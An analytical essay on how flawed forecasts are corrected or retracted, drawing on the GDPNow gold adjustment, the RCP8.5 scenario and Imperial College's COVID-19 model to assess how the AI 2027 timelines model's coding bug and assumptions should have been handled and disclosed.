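$$\text{GDP}=C+I+G+(X-M)$$

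GDP is the sum of household spending, investment, government spending, and exports minus imports. Subtracting imports normally cancels out foreign goods that the other terms already include. A car from Japan, for example, adds to household spending and to imports, and leaves GDP unchanged. But the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the official figures, doesn't count imported gold bars as investment. A model that subtracts the gold as an import, without having included it in another term, therefore underestimates GDP.

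This hardly mattered while the United States imported $1 billion to $4 billion of gold a month. According to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow and the Gold Factor* (2025), imports rose to more than $13 billion in December 2024 and almost $34 billion in January. When the January trade data came out on 28 February, GDPNow's estimate of annualized first-quarter growth fell from 2.3% to −1.5%.

A rough calculation suggests that the rise in gold imports could shift an estimate of annualized growth by about 2.5 percentage points. *Atlanta Fed introduces new GDP estimation model adjusted for gold trade*, a report on mining.com, gives imports of physical gold as $2.08 billion in November, $28.69 billion in January and $22.96 billion in February. The January and February total was about $47 billion more than two months of imports at the November level. The US economy produces roughly $7.5 trillion a quarter,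 so this is about 0.6% of quarterly GDP, which is multiplied by about four to get the effect on the annual rate.

On 6 March, six days after the drop, the Atlanta Fed began publishing a second estimate that left out gold, which it could do without anyone else's permission. The standard estimate fell as low as −3.7% on 1 April, and on 24 April it was −2.5% while the adjusted one was −0.4%, as investingLive's *Atlanta GDPNow growth estimate adjusted for exports and imports of gold* (2025) reported. The 2.1-point gap is close to the rough calculation. The adjustment changed the estimate from a sharp contraction to a very slight one. The first official estimate, on 30 April, was −0.3%.

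Gold explained only part of the difference between GDPNow and other forecasts. Patrick Higgins (2025), who developed the model, wrote in *The Switch* that its forecasts for a handful of smaller components were also more pessimistic than other forecasters'. He decided to make the gold-adjusted version the main one from the second quarter, since gold might distort that quarter too.

Running both versions, rather than quietly replacing the model, let readers see how much of the bad news came from gold. It also made it possible to check whether the adjustment changed the estimate when the problem was absent. This matters because an economist who dislikes a number can usually find an adjustment that improves it. The Atlanta Fed's *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (2025) extended the adjusted version back to 26 February, the last estimate before the surge appeared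 in the data. The two versions were nearly identical on that date.

The same review is less strict in measuring the model's past accuracy. It uses the standard forecasts up to 26 February and the adjusted ones from then on, although the adjusted version didn't exist until 6 March. This leaves out the −1.5% forecast that made the news. The Atlanta Fed disclosed this choice, but anyone judging what the public was told at the time should use the standard model's forecasts for that week.

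### A scenario that became implausible

RCP8.5 is a scenario, a set of assumptions about future emissions that scientists feed into climate models to find out how much warming would follow. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Researchers set up the scenario in 2007 as the top of a range, and SSP5-8.5 replaced it in the next generation of climate models. RCP8.5 had no bug or false data, but many studies and news reports came to treat the top of the range as where the world was heading, although neither scenario came with a probability. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that people should stop calling RCP8.5 "business as usual".

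ScenarioMIP, the group that coordinates scenarios for the climate models used in IPCC reports, published a new set in April 2026 with no scenario as high as SSP5-8.5. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Piers Forster, explains that the paper presenting the new set, by Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, describes such high emissions as having "become implausible". The paper cites cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. Total carbon dioxide emissions in the new top scenario are about 40% lower than in SSP5-8.5, according to *RCP8.5*, an article from CEI, an advocacy group that opposes climate regulation.

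The group also revised the low end of the range. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* explains that, in the group's preliminary estimates, even the lowest scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century. Warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the highest scenario, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond. The extremes moved closer together, but the conclusion that more emissions mean more warming didn't change.

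President Trump announced that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". Scientists on the blog RealClimate (2026) replied that every round of climate modelling gets new scenarios and that researchers had expected this set for years. RealClimate is right about the schedule, and Trump was wrong about who had acted and about what a scenario is. But the change was slightly more than a routine update, because the paper also judged the old emissions implausible. Under the IPCC's error protocol this wouldn't count as an error, since the judgement rests largely on events after 2007.

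Old studies that used the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 still show what would happen if emissions rose that high, but such a rise is now considered less likely. Retiring the scenario doesn't correct studies that presented their results as the expected future.

### Rerunning the Imperial College model

Critics of Imperial College London's COVID-19 model demanded more than critics in any of the other cases here, and achieved the least. Neil Ferguson and colleagues published *Report 9* on the college's website on 16 March 2020, without peer review. *Report 9* estimated that an uncontrolled epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, and that measures that only slowed the virus might halve those numbers. Britain went into lockdown a week later, and the report became the best-known argument for it.

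The program simulated the spread of infection through households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. Ferguson said on Twitter that he had written its thousands of lines of undocumented code more than 13 years earlier to model influenza. In late April, Imperial released a version that programmers from Microsoft and GitHub had helped to clean up. In May a software engineer using the pseudonym Sue Denim reviewed it on the website Lockdown Sceptics and called for the retraction of every paper based on the code. The main complaint was that two runs with identical settings, including the starting point for the random numbers, could give different results.

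This was a fault because it made other bugs harder to find, but it didn't necessarily make the forecast wrong. Who infects whom in the simulation depends on chance, so its users already average over many runs, and a little extra randomness doesn't push that average up or down.

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the released code with the settings for *Report 9* to check whether it produced the published numbers. At the end of May he issued a certificate stating that he had reproduced the report's main results with only small differences. He didn't assess whether the assumptions about the virus were right.

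The headline number didn't depend much on the code in any case. In the simplest textbook model of an epidemic, the share $z$ of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies

$$z=1-e^{-R_0 z}$$

where $R_0$ is the number of people each case infects at the start. *Report 9* used 2.4, which gives 88%. It also assumed that 0.9% of infected people die. For a population of 65 million, that makes about 515,000 deaths. The agreement with 510,000 is partly luck, since the full simulation had 81% of people infected, but a pocket calculator gets close to the famous number without any of Ferguson's code. The simulation mattered much more for comparing policies, such as closing schools or isolating households.

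In a later study, published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2021, Wouter Edeling and colleagues found a weakness that Eglen's check could not have revealed. They varied the program's inputs and found that 19 of the 940 had most of the influence on the results. The program could amplify uncertainty about those inputs up to threefold. Outside checks of the code therefore left the direction and size of *Report 9*'s conclusion unchanged, but its estimates of what each policy would achieve should have had wider ranges.

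### What a forecast on a private website has in common with these

The responses took anything from six days to 19 years:

| Case | Who decided | Time to the response | Change in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate damage paper | *Nature*, with the authors' agreement | 20 months after publication, 4 after the first critique | Same direction, size disputed |
| Himalayan glaciers | IPCC leaders | Nearly 3 years after publication | Same direction, date removed |
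| GDPNow | Atlanta Fed | 6 days after the distorted estimate | Size, by about 2 points |
| RCP8.5 | ScenarioMIP | 19 years after its design | Same direction, lower top end |
| Imperial model | Imperial's team, after an outside check | About 11 weeks after publication | Neither |

A group that publishes an AI forecast on its own website can correct it as quickly as the Atlanta Fed can, because the same people control the model and the page. Lifland changed the AI 2027 timelines model within about five weeks of publication. But the Atlanta Fed's economists can check GDPNow against an official GDP estimate every quarter, so they soon learn whether an adjustment helped. An AI forecaster may wait years to find out, or may never know. The timelines forecast assumed that governments would not slow AI down, just as Ferguson's largest number assumed that nobody would try to control the virus. Once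 people act on such a warning, its assumption no longer holds and the forecast can't be scored directly.

The biggest difference with AI forecasts is that nobody can overrule their authors. Kotz and his colleagues had a corrected version ready, with its main conclusions intact, but *Nature* decided that a correction wasn't enough. Titotal could publish a critique of AI 2027 and receive a reward for it, but could not put a notice on the AI Futures Project's page. The Imperial report also had no journal to retract it, so an outside check could only persuade people.

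The two sides also have no written definition of an error to argue from. Under the IPCC's rules, the bug in the AI 2027 research speed-up would clearly count as an error, because its authors could have found it before publication. The 45% weight on superexponential growth would mostly count as a difference of opinion. The complaint about the RE-Bench fit, which the authors partly conceded and partly denied, might have ended as a contested erratum, which would have shown readers the disagreement on the forecast's own page. The rules would not necessarily have made the authors faster, though, because the IPCC sets no deadline for authors who accept an error and can write the correction themselves, and the AI Futures Project's slowest notes were about points it had already conceded.

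The problems in the climate damage paper came to light because Kotz and his colleagues had published their data and code. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang could therefore remove one country at a time, and Schötz could recompute the uncertainty. AI 2027 also published its data and code, so titotal could run its timelines model backwards. The glacier forecast had no code to run, and finding the mistake meant tracing a sentence back through a magazine to a Russian glaciologist. Many AI forecasts are closer to the glacier case, since their most important inputs are one person's judgement and have no source to trace.

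## When should a flawed forecast be retracted rather than corrected?

Scientific journals have written rules for choosing between a correction and a retraction. Forecasters who publish on their own websites aren't bound by these rules, but they could adopt them, and critics could cite them when calling for a correction or retraction. The main test is whether readers can still rely on the findings. This works well for a paper that reports a measurement but less well for a forecast, because a forecast's finding is a probability that rests partly on the forecaster's judgement.

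### What the rules say

Many journal editors look to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a British charity, for advice. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) reserve retraction for articles with flaws so serious that readers cannot rely on their findings and conclusions. The flaws can result from honest error or misconduct, since retraction is meant to correct the literature and not to punish authors. The editor makes the final decision, unless they have a conflict of interest.

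A small error that leaves the conclusions intact calls only for a correction, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance*. In a summary of its previous guidelines, from 2019, COPE (2020) also advised against retracting when the main findings were still reliable and a correction would do, but it gave a miscalculation as an example of a major error that could justify retraction.

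Editors often can't decide straight away, so COPE also has guidelines on "expressions of concern", which are notices warning readers that an article may be unreliable. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* explains that editors should publish one if the concerns are substantial and credible but the editors don't yet know enough to choose between a correction and a retraction. They should also publish one if an investigation will take several months. The notice can lead to a correction, a retraction or no change, and it can stay up permanently if nobody settles the matter.

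*Corrections and Version Control*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires corrections for errors of fact that somebody should have recognised at the time of publication. Matters of debate and changes in science or methods don't count as errors. If an honest coding error or miscalculation makes numbers wrong throughout an article, the journal should publish a correction, as long as the direction and implications of the results stay the same.

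If an error substantially changes the results, a journal can use "retraction with republication", in which it retracts the article, publishes a corrected version and explains the difference. ICMJE allows this if the error was unintentional, the underlying science appears valid, and the new version passes further review. *The Lancet* has used this procedure for articles that had errors throughout but still contained important findings.

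Preprint servers, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, are more like a forecaster's website, because authors can withdraw their own work. On arXiv, they can't delete a paper once it is public. According to arXiv's help page *Withdrawing an article*, a withdrawal adds a new version that gives the reason and has no direct link to the full text, while earlier versions stay readable. Authors may not withdraw a paper just because they are updating it, and should post a replacement instead. The biology server bioRxiv also keeps the old text, and stamps "Withdrawn" across every earlier PDF. Its *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) explains that since August 2023 it has also put the word at the start of the paper's title data, so that people who find the paper through a search engine will see it.

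These withdrawals work like retractions, since the old text stays up with a warning. Even journals use the terms inconsistently, and some call a retraction an "erratum" or a "withdrawal", according to the Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature*. Authors withdraw their own work fairly readily. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, describes a collection of about 14,000 papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv, more than 6,000 of them because of factual or methodological errors.

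### Can readers "rely on" a forecast?

COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* can apply outside journals, since a footnote in the 2019 version allowed for their use with preprints and other published documents. But when forecasters publish on their own site, they are also the editors, which is the sort of conflict of interest that would disqualify a journal editor from deciding whether to retract. This removes the pressure to retract, but forecasters can still issue a retraction without anyone's permission. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* says that ideally an article's own authors should issue its retraction.

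A bigger difficulty is that a forecast's finding is a probability. The April 2025 version of AI 2027's time-horizon method gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and the fully repaired version gave about 30%. Whether a reader could rely on the old number depends on what they were using it for. Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$ if the superhuman coder arrives by then. It is worth taking if

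$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

where $p$ is the probability of arrival. If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, both forecasts recommend it. If it costs two fifths, only the April forecast does. The error would have misled the second reader into a bad decision and made no difference to the first.

ICMJE's test, whether the direction of the results has changed, doesn't help much either. A medical trial's results have a direction because the drug either helped or harmed. A forecast could be said to change direction when its probability crosses 50%, as in a fall from 55% to 30%, but few people plan for AI based only on which side of 50% a forecast falls.

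Inputs chosen by judgement raise a different problem. Under ICMJE's rules, as under the IPCC's, the 45% weight on superexponential growth would be a matter of debate and need no correction. Forecasters could exploit this by presenting a growth rate as their opinion, because an error in deriving the same rate from data can require a retraction. Applied strictly, the rules would therefore favour forecasters who show less evidence. ICMJE's rules could help prevent this because they also allow retraction for inappropriate methodology, but somebody would still have to decide when a guess is so poorly founded that using it counts as inappropriate.

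Forecasts also depend on other people's data. Among COPE's grounds for retraction, Science Editor lists a meta-analysis or systematic review whose conclusions rely on content that has since been corrected or retracted. A forecast that extrapolates other researchers' measurements is in a similar position. METR corrected its time horizons in March 2026, but retracting a forecast just because it used the old ones would be excessive when the correction makes little difference, as with AI 2027's starting point. It makes more sense to rerun the model with the corrected data and see how much the forecast changes.

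Expressions of concern fit forecasts much better, because they don't require anyone to decide immediately whether the finding is unreliable. COPE's advice would have supported a notice at the top of the timelines supplement between titotal's critique in June 2025 and the authors' full reply in December. The notice could have included a link to the critique and a statement that the authors were still checking how much it changed the dates.

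### The case for retraction

No prominent critic appears to have asked the AI Futures Project to retract AI 2027. titotal called the timelines model bad and objected to how people were using it, but he asked readers to give its authors time to respond. According to Zvi, the economist Tyler Cowen saw the episode as support for his view that warnings about AI need traditional peer review and formal modelling, which would happen before publication. By contrast, the software engineer who reviewed Imperial College's COVID-19 code called for retractions.

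Some critics have accused the scenario of a different fault, misrepresenting research. *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a paper about teaching AIs to solve hard problems by breaking them into easier ones, and points out that the researchers tested their method on only five "toy algorithmic tasks". If AI 2027 overstated what that paper found, its authors should correct the description, but the correction would not affect the timelines model.

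Still, the critics' complaints can support a serious argument for retraction. The simulations and supplements made AI 2027 look like research, which for titotal set it apart from other stories about the future. By its authors' count, almost a million people visited the site in the first few weeks. Lifland later acknowledged that Alexander and others had sometimes cited the length of the supporting research as a reason to take the scenario seriously. titotal also said he had seen people base life decisions on it. If part of that research contained a serious bug, the scenario gained credibility from work that didn't deserve it, and a note deep in a supplement doesn't undo that. Retraction is the only response whose whole purpose is to tell people to stop relying on something.

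One defence of the scenario is that it never rested on the model. A commenter on LessWrong described the timelines supplement as a check that the authors' existing view didn't contradict reasonable assumptions. The defence mostly holds for the plot, which the authors had largely written before the supplement. But Lifland said in the same discussion that the modelling had changed both his and Kokotajlo's beliefs about timelines. And if the model had little to do with the conclusion, it's hard to see why it should have made the conclusion more credible. The defence is a reason to keep the story if the model is retracted, but it also weakens the case for presenting the two together.

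Another argument against retraction is that many readers would conclude that superhuman coders aren't coming soon, which a 30% chance by the end of 2027 doesn't support. They might also suspect fraud. The Council of Science Editors notes that the organisations that index journal articles don't distinguish corrections for honest error from corrections for misconduct. A clear notice can prevent both misunderstandings by giving the cause of the error and the repaired estimate, so retraction with republication suits forecasts better than retraction alone.

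Defenders also argue that acting on the forecast did little harm. One reader of titotal's critique thought that saving less for a few years or putting off having children was a fair hedge against the real possibility of transformative AI this century. The reader also argued that most people do far too little about AI, so those who reacted to AI 2027 were probably closer to the right response than those who ignored it. Even if that is true, it doesn't help anyone who was deciding between two and five years of savings, and correcting the probability wouldn't harm people who would have acted on a lower one anyway.

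There is a strong case for retracting the model's published dates but a weak one for retracting the story. The April medians are useful only for judging the forecast's record. Much of the story doesn't depend on them, and its main warning doesn't require the median to fall in 2027.

### Correction and the "least bad" model

Zvi strongly opposed Cowen's view that AI 2027 should have gone through traditional peer review. "This is the peer! This is the review!" Zvi wrote of titotal's critique. On this view, publishing a detailed forecast with its code is the best way to find its mistakes, and the right response is to fix them and carry on. If each admitted error led to a retraction, forecasters would have good reason to publish less of the detail that lets others find errors.

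Review before publication doesn't reliably catch errors. AI 2027 had hundreds of reviewers, according to its authors, although some saw only parts of the text, and the speed-up bug was still there at publication. Outsiders with the code noticed the bug's effects within about two months. *Nature* also retracted a climate damage paper that had passed peer review with faulty data.

When open review depends on a forecast's popularity, it comes after most people have already seen the claim, and a less famous forecast might never be reviewed. Zvi noticed this weakness too. titotal had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, and examined the model only because the story kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. Another commenter proposed a compromise in which an independent editor would recruit anonymous reviewers and decide with them whether the authors'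 changes were good enough. This would also provide the outside judge that COPE's rules assume. It would take a lot of reviewers' time, though, and the climate paper shows that it wouldn't catch every error.

In his June reply to titotal, Lifland also defended keeping the model in use because he considered it the "least bad" model of AI timelines. He said that publishing it let people see where the authors' estimates came from and gave other forecasters something to improve. Zvi agreed that nobody had offered a better attempt, and added that people have to make decisions about AI whether or not a good model exists. If they don't use this one, they will use some other model or an unstated hunch.

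Critics replied that being better than the alternatives doesn't make a model good enough to use. One of them wrote on LessWrong that an analysis "isn't graded on a curve", and Lifland accepted that its absolute usefulness matters too. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader gave two examples of models that seemed worse than having no model. One was the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. The other was a well-known paper on government debt that politicians used to justify austerity. It averaged only 15 of its 20 or so countries because of a spreadsheet error.

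titotal declined to offer a replacement model. He recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI, and warned against actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong. Lifland mostly agreed with this advice as it applied to timelines, but pointed out that it's hard to choose such plans without a rough idea of how likely each outcome is. A plan that prepares equally for AI next year and AI in 50 years may do neither well.

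Much of this dispute comes down to how much weight people give the model. Suppose a reader also has several other ways of estimating the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and they average 10%. If the reader gives AI 2027's model a weight of $w$, the combined estimate is

$$P=w\,p_{\text{model}}+(1-w)\times 10\%$$

A reader who trusts the April model completely adopts its 55% forecast, while one who gives it a weight of one fifth arrives at 19%. With the repaired model's 30% forecast, their estimates fall to 30% and 14%. The errors therefore raised the first reader's estimate by 25 percentage points and the second's by only 5.

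In principle, a reader who knows how unreliable a model is can't expect to do worse by looking at it, because they can always give it no weight, but a reader who greatly overestimates it can easily do worse. So Lifland's argument is a good reason to publish an imperfect model only if readers can tell how imperfect it is. It is a poor reason to leave a known error uncorrected, since the repaired model is less bad.

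### Keeping the old forecast for scoring

A forecaster can also publish a new forecast and leave the old one available. arXiv treats this as the normal way to update a paper. Its help page *Submission Version Availability* says that each public version becomes a permanent part of the scientific record. Forecasts need such a record even more than papers do, because people judge forecasters by comparing their forecasts with what happened.

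The choice of version can matter a lot. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. These are the scores for the two versions of AI 2027's time-horizon method on whether a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027:

| Outcome | April version (55%) | Repaired version (30%) |
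|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Doesn't arrive | 0.30 | 0.09 |

If the forecasters could wait for the outcome before choosing which version counts, they would score 0.20 or 0.09. They could claim the April version as a success if it came true, and say they had already disowned it if it didn't. The only way to prevent this is to keep both versions, with their dates, and score each one. The AI Futures Project could grade AI 2027's predictions for 2025 because the original text was still available to compare with events.

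This is a conclusive argument against deleting a forecast, but not against retracting it. Journals and preprint servers keep retracted work readable, and a forecast with a retraction notice can still be scored. The forecaster should still be held to that score, because people were using the forecast until the notice appeared.

Publishing a newer forecast is enough when the old one was sound and only the data have changed. For example, Cotra replaced her January 2026 prediction about time horizons in March. A retraction would have wrongly suggested that the January prediction contained a mistake. When the old forecast did contain a mistake, publishing a newer one isn't enough, because readers may reasonably assume that the old model is still good and only its inputs are outdated, and go on using it.

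### Calling a guess a guess

titotal's closing complaint was mainly about presentation. He had no objection to rough models or to science fiction stories, and had written some science fiction himself. He wrote that he was "against people treating shoddy toy models as rigorous research". If this is the main fault, the best remedy is a plain label, and neither a retraction nor a new simulation would address it. A reader who knows that most of the numbers are somebody's best guess can use the forecast as an informed opinion with the arithmetic shown.

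Lifland defended much of the original presentation. The front page called the scenario a best guess and described predicting superhuman AI as an impossible task, like predicting how a third world war would go. The supplement showed results for three different forecasters or groups side by side, which implied that different guesses lead to very different dates. He hadn't thought to add a prominent disclaimer, perhaps because it seemed obvious to him that any such forecast relies on intuition. But the announcement on social media had called the scenario "deeply researched", and he accepted that people could have taken this too strongly.

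One critic suggested labelling the graphs "for illustrative purposes only". Lifland thought this went too far because the graphs, apart from the publicised one he had already apologised for, came from a model he believed deserved substantial weight. His objection is reasonable, because if a forecaster relies on a model, labelling its forecast as something to ignore is as inaccurate as overselling it. It would be more accurate to mark which inputs were measured and which were judgements, and to say how much the result depends on the judgements.

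Labels have limits, though. Calling the speed-up formula a rough guess would not have made the program compute what Lifland intended. A general disclaimer can even make errors harder to deal with if the forecaster answers every criticism by saying the model was only ever approximate. Cotra's 2020 report shows that an honest warning can fail when it sits in a section few people read. Forecasters should label their guesses before publication, because a label added later also has to correct earlier readers' views of how solid the forecast is.

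### Choosing a response

The choice between retracting and correcting a forecast should depend on both the kind of error and its effect on the headline claim. A dramatic coding mistake may change the result very little, while a forecast may depend entirely on an assumption that nobody can prove wrong. A simple test of the effect is whether the claim people repeat would still be true after the fix.

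| Kind of error | Headline survives the fix | Headline doesn't survive |
|---|---|---|
| Coding bug or wrong input data | Correct | Retract and republish the repaired forecast |
| Misleading description of a sound model | Correct the description | Retract the headline and state what the model really found |
| Unsupported assumption presented as a finding | Correct, and label it as a guess | Retract, and republish only with better support or as one possible scenario |
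| Disputed guess, already labelled as one | Leave it and link to the dispute | Leave it, and publish the result under both views |
| New data, with no mistake in the old work | Supersede at the next update | Supersede immediately |

If forecasters don't yet know whether the headline forecast still holds after an error is found, they should post an expression of concern while they find out. A forecast that simply doesn't come true should be scored rather than corrected or retracted.

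When the alleged error is a disputed guess, fixing it means replacing the author's value with the critics'. Lifland did roughly this in June 2025. He reported that his updated model gave about a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, depending on the method, and that someone very confident that growth wasn't inherently superexponential should still get more than 10%. He hadn't yet fixed the speed-up bug, so those figures were too high, but readers could use them to see how much the disagreement mattered without having to settle it.

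The April version of AI 2027's timelines model falls mainly in the table's first row because of the bug, though it also ignored diminishing returns to research. The repairs moved its time-horizon median from 2027 to late 2029, so the table's recommendation is to retract the April results and republish the supplement with results from the repaired model.

ICMJE's three conditions mostly support this. The error appears to have been honest. It is harder to say whether the underlying approach is valid, since titotal rejects its basic structure and the authors defend it, but under ICMJE's rules that disagreement is a matter of debate. The AI Futures Project has no editor to arrange the further review, but it could have asked Johnson and titotal, who already knew the code. It completed most of the republication by annotating the supplement and building a new model, but left out the retraction,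 which needed only a sentence at the top telling readers not to use the April medians.

Lifland's personal median had been 2030 all along, close to the repaired model's result, which is a good reason to leave his final judgement in the republished supplement as a dated record. It doesn't justify keeping the model's own dates, which the supplement presented separately. The scenario needs only a correction, because it claimed that superhuman coders might arrive in 2027, and that still has a 30% probability.

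The Chinchilla paper also had a coding bug, but it needs a correction rather than a retraction because its main advice still holds. That advice, to increase model size and training data at the same rate, didn't depend on the faulty formula alone. Hoffmann and colleagues could replace the published numbers by posting a new version of the preprint, and arXiv would keep the original available.

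## What should a correction disclose?

Forecasters who correct or retract a forecast also have to tell readers what changed. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project edited its announcement of the AI Futures Model, noting beside one graph that it had fixed "an issue" and moved the new dates for the superhuman coder "back slightly". The note is dated and in the right place, but readers can't tell from it what the issue was, how far the dates moved, or whether "back" means earlier or later.

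A useful notice needs only a few more lines. For the bug in AI 2027's research speed-up, it could have looked roughly like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What was wrong | The program applied exponential growth to the whole speed-up instead of only the part above 1, which made the forecast dates too early |
| Who found it | titotal reported the symptoms, and the authors traced them to a bug |
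| When | In the code from April 2025, symptoms reported in June, bug acknowledged in December |
| Outputs affected | Arrival dates and probabilities for the superhuman coder |
| Old and new values | Time-horizon median: February 2029 before, November 2029 after (including a few small fixes) |
| Not rerun | The versions with Jurkovic's and FutureSearch's estimates |
| Originals | Links to the April and May texts, each with its own code |

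Publishers and statistics offices have rules that cover most of these items. The closest to a checklist is *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) from NISO, the US standards body for publishers and libraries. It excludes ordinary corrections from its scope but adds that its minimum requirements may be relevant to them (section 1.1). For statistics, the central rule is Practice 3.9 of the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics 3.0* (2025). It requires producers of official statistics in the UK to release corrections as soon as possible, "being clear about the nature and scale of change". Any organisation, including an AI forecasting group, can adopt the code's principles voluntarily.

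### The items in detail

A correction should identify the faulty step and which way it pushed the forecast. The *Error correction policy* (2023) of Insee, France's statistics office, requires the office to explain where a major error came from and how it fixed it (section 3.2). NISO only recommends giving the reason for a retraction (section 5.2), because the law can limit what a publisher may reveal, for example about misconduct. The law rarely prevents a forecaster from disclosing that a formula was wrong.

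Naming the person who found the error gives them credit and lets readers look up the original complaint. It also helps readers judge how well the team's own checks work. If outsiders find every serious mistake, readers should expect more mistakes that nobody has found yet. NISO's list of fields includes the notice's author but not the finder, so forecasters would have to add a field for the finder, and leave it blank if the finder prefers not to be named.

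A notice needs several dates so readers can tell how long the error affected the forecast and how long the team knew about it. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, gives a report's original publication date and its revision date. The revision date should be when the change became public, which for Lifland's May 2025 revision was in June.

A correction should show the old and new values side by side. Defra (2020), the UK's environment department, promises "a direct comparison of original and revised estimates" in section 4 of its policy. For a forecast, both values must also be the same statistic. AI 2027's original time-horizon method gave August 2027 as the median of its simulation. With every parameter at its middle value, the method gave January 2027 if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential. Any of these dates could correctly be reported as the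 old value, so a forecaster could make the same revision look up to 20 months larger or smaller by choosing a different one.

Readers also need to know what the team did not recheck. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast, for example, also filled in research speed-ups between milestones, so someone who heard about the bug in the timelines code would want to know whether anybody had looked for it there too. Under the Scottish Government's *Producing official statistics*, staff must establish the full extent of an error before they issue corrected figures. A small team may not manage that, but it can list what it hasn't examined. Similarly, NISO no longer recommends "partial retractions" (section 7.6) because readers can't easily tell which parts of the article they may still rely on.

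Statistics offices often take down wrong figures. Insee normally deletes them permanently, with exceptions such as the consumer price index, and Defra removes superseded versions. When DSIT replaces a regularly updated spreadsheet, it files the old edition and supplies it on request. This makes sense for statistics, since most users want the best current number and might copy the wrong one. Forecasters need the original probabilities for scoring, so they should follow the publishers and keep the original version on display.

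The frozen original should include its code. Practices 10.2, 10.5 and 10.7 of the UK code cover providing code where appropriate, making statistics reproducible and archiving them. A repository link usually leads to the newest version of the code, so the notice should link to the exact version that produced the old numbers. The original also has to stay frozen, without an unexplained update date like the one on the article by Schwarz and colleagues.

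### Where and when to publish the notice

Insee places correction notes at the error or as near to it as possible, and adds another in a prominent position if the error is major. It keeps notes up permanently where it can. NISO recommends that retraction notices be free to read and that the notice and the article link to each other, ideally at the top of the page (section 3). If a work has several notices, NISO suggests listing them in date order so that readers can follow what happened (section 4.2). Under these practices, a note about the speed-up bug would have appeared in the summary table at the top of the AI 2027 timelines page as well as in the section on speed-ups.

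Publishers can warn readers about an error before working out its full effect, which can take months. Under section 3.1 of its policy, Insee first reports a major error with a precise description, a date by which it will correct the error, the cause if known, and a rough estimate of the impact if possible. DSIT adds a note that the figures may change. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, allows at most 30 working days to correct less significant errors. If it can't immediately fix an error reported by an outside user, it keeps that user informed.

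Small errors don't need the full procedure. STATEC, Luxembourg's statistics office, fixes typing mistakes without a note and marks minor corrections with "corrected version of" and a date. It treats errors as serious if they mislead large groups of users. Eurostat counts any error in the headline figures of a news release as significant. When it finds one, it contacts the journalists and agencies that received the original and publishes a new version marked "revised" with an explanation.

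Forecasters could combine these approaches. If an error changes the published headline date or probability, it needs a full notice immediately. If its effect is smaller than the simulation's noise, which was a month or two in the AI 2027 model, it can go in a dated list and wait for the next update. The list matters because several small errors in the same direction can add up to a large one.

### Splitting a revised date by cause

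When a forecast date moves by three years, the reason affects what readers should learn from it:

| Cause | What it means for readers |
|---|---|
| Bug fix | The old date never followed from the forecaster's own assumptions |
| New modelling choice | The new date is convincing only if they accept the choice |
| New data | Other forecasts based on the same trend should probably move too |
| Changed definition | The forecaster may expect the same future as before |
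| Changed judgement | The forecaster's opinion has moved, perhaps without a new result to check |

Statistics offices already separate some of these causes. Insee distinguishes errors, which come from accidents in producing or publishing data, from revisions, which come from better data or new methods. Defra's section 3 has separate categories for data changes, errors and methodology changes. Official statistics seldom need a category for changed judgement, but AI forecasts do, because forecasters adjust their model's output before publishing a final date.

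If a correction doesn't separate the effect of fixing errors from the effect of new evidence, readers can mistake a fix to the model for news about AI. For example, the AI Futures Project's explanation of Lifland's two-year shift in July 2025 combined faults in a program with a finding about programmers. Readers can also count the same evidence twice. If two groups move their forecasts later because of the same METR measurement, that is one reason to expect slower progress, not two. If each group moved its forecast because it found a bug in its own code, neither shift is evidence that AI has slowed down.

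Dividing a shift between causes is harder than it looks, as a simple invented model shows. Suppose a forecaster estimates the months until a milestone as

$$T=\frac{G}{S}$$

where $G$ is the gap, measured in months of work at today's pace, and $S$ is how many of those months of work AI developers get through in a calendar month. The forecaster starts with a gap of 60 and a speed of 2, so the milestone is 30 months away. Then a critic shows that the gap should be 80 and the speed 1.25. The corrected estimate is 64 months, which is 34 months longer. How much of that comes from each mistake depends on which one the forecaster fixes first:

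| Order of fixes | Estimate after the first fix | Months due to speed | Months due to gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed first | 60 / 1.25 = 48 | 18 | 16 |
| Gap first | 80 / 2 = 40 | 24 | 10 |
| Average of both orders | – | 21 | 13 |

Working more slowly adds more time when there is more work to do, so the speed error appears larger if the forecaster corrects the gap first. Neither order is more correct, so a forecaster embarrassed about the speed error could fix it first and report 18 months instead of 24 without writing anything false. Averaging over the possible orders removes this choice, and the parts still add up to 34. Game theorists call the result the Shapley value and use it to divide a shared gain fairly between the people who produced it.

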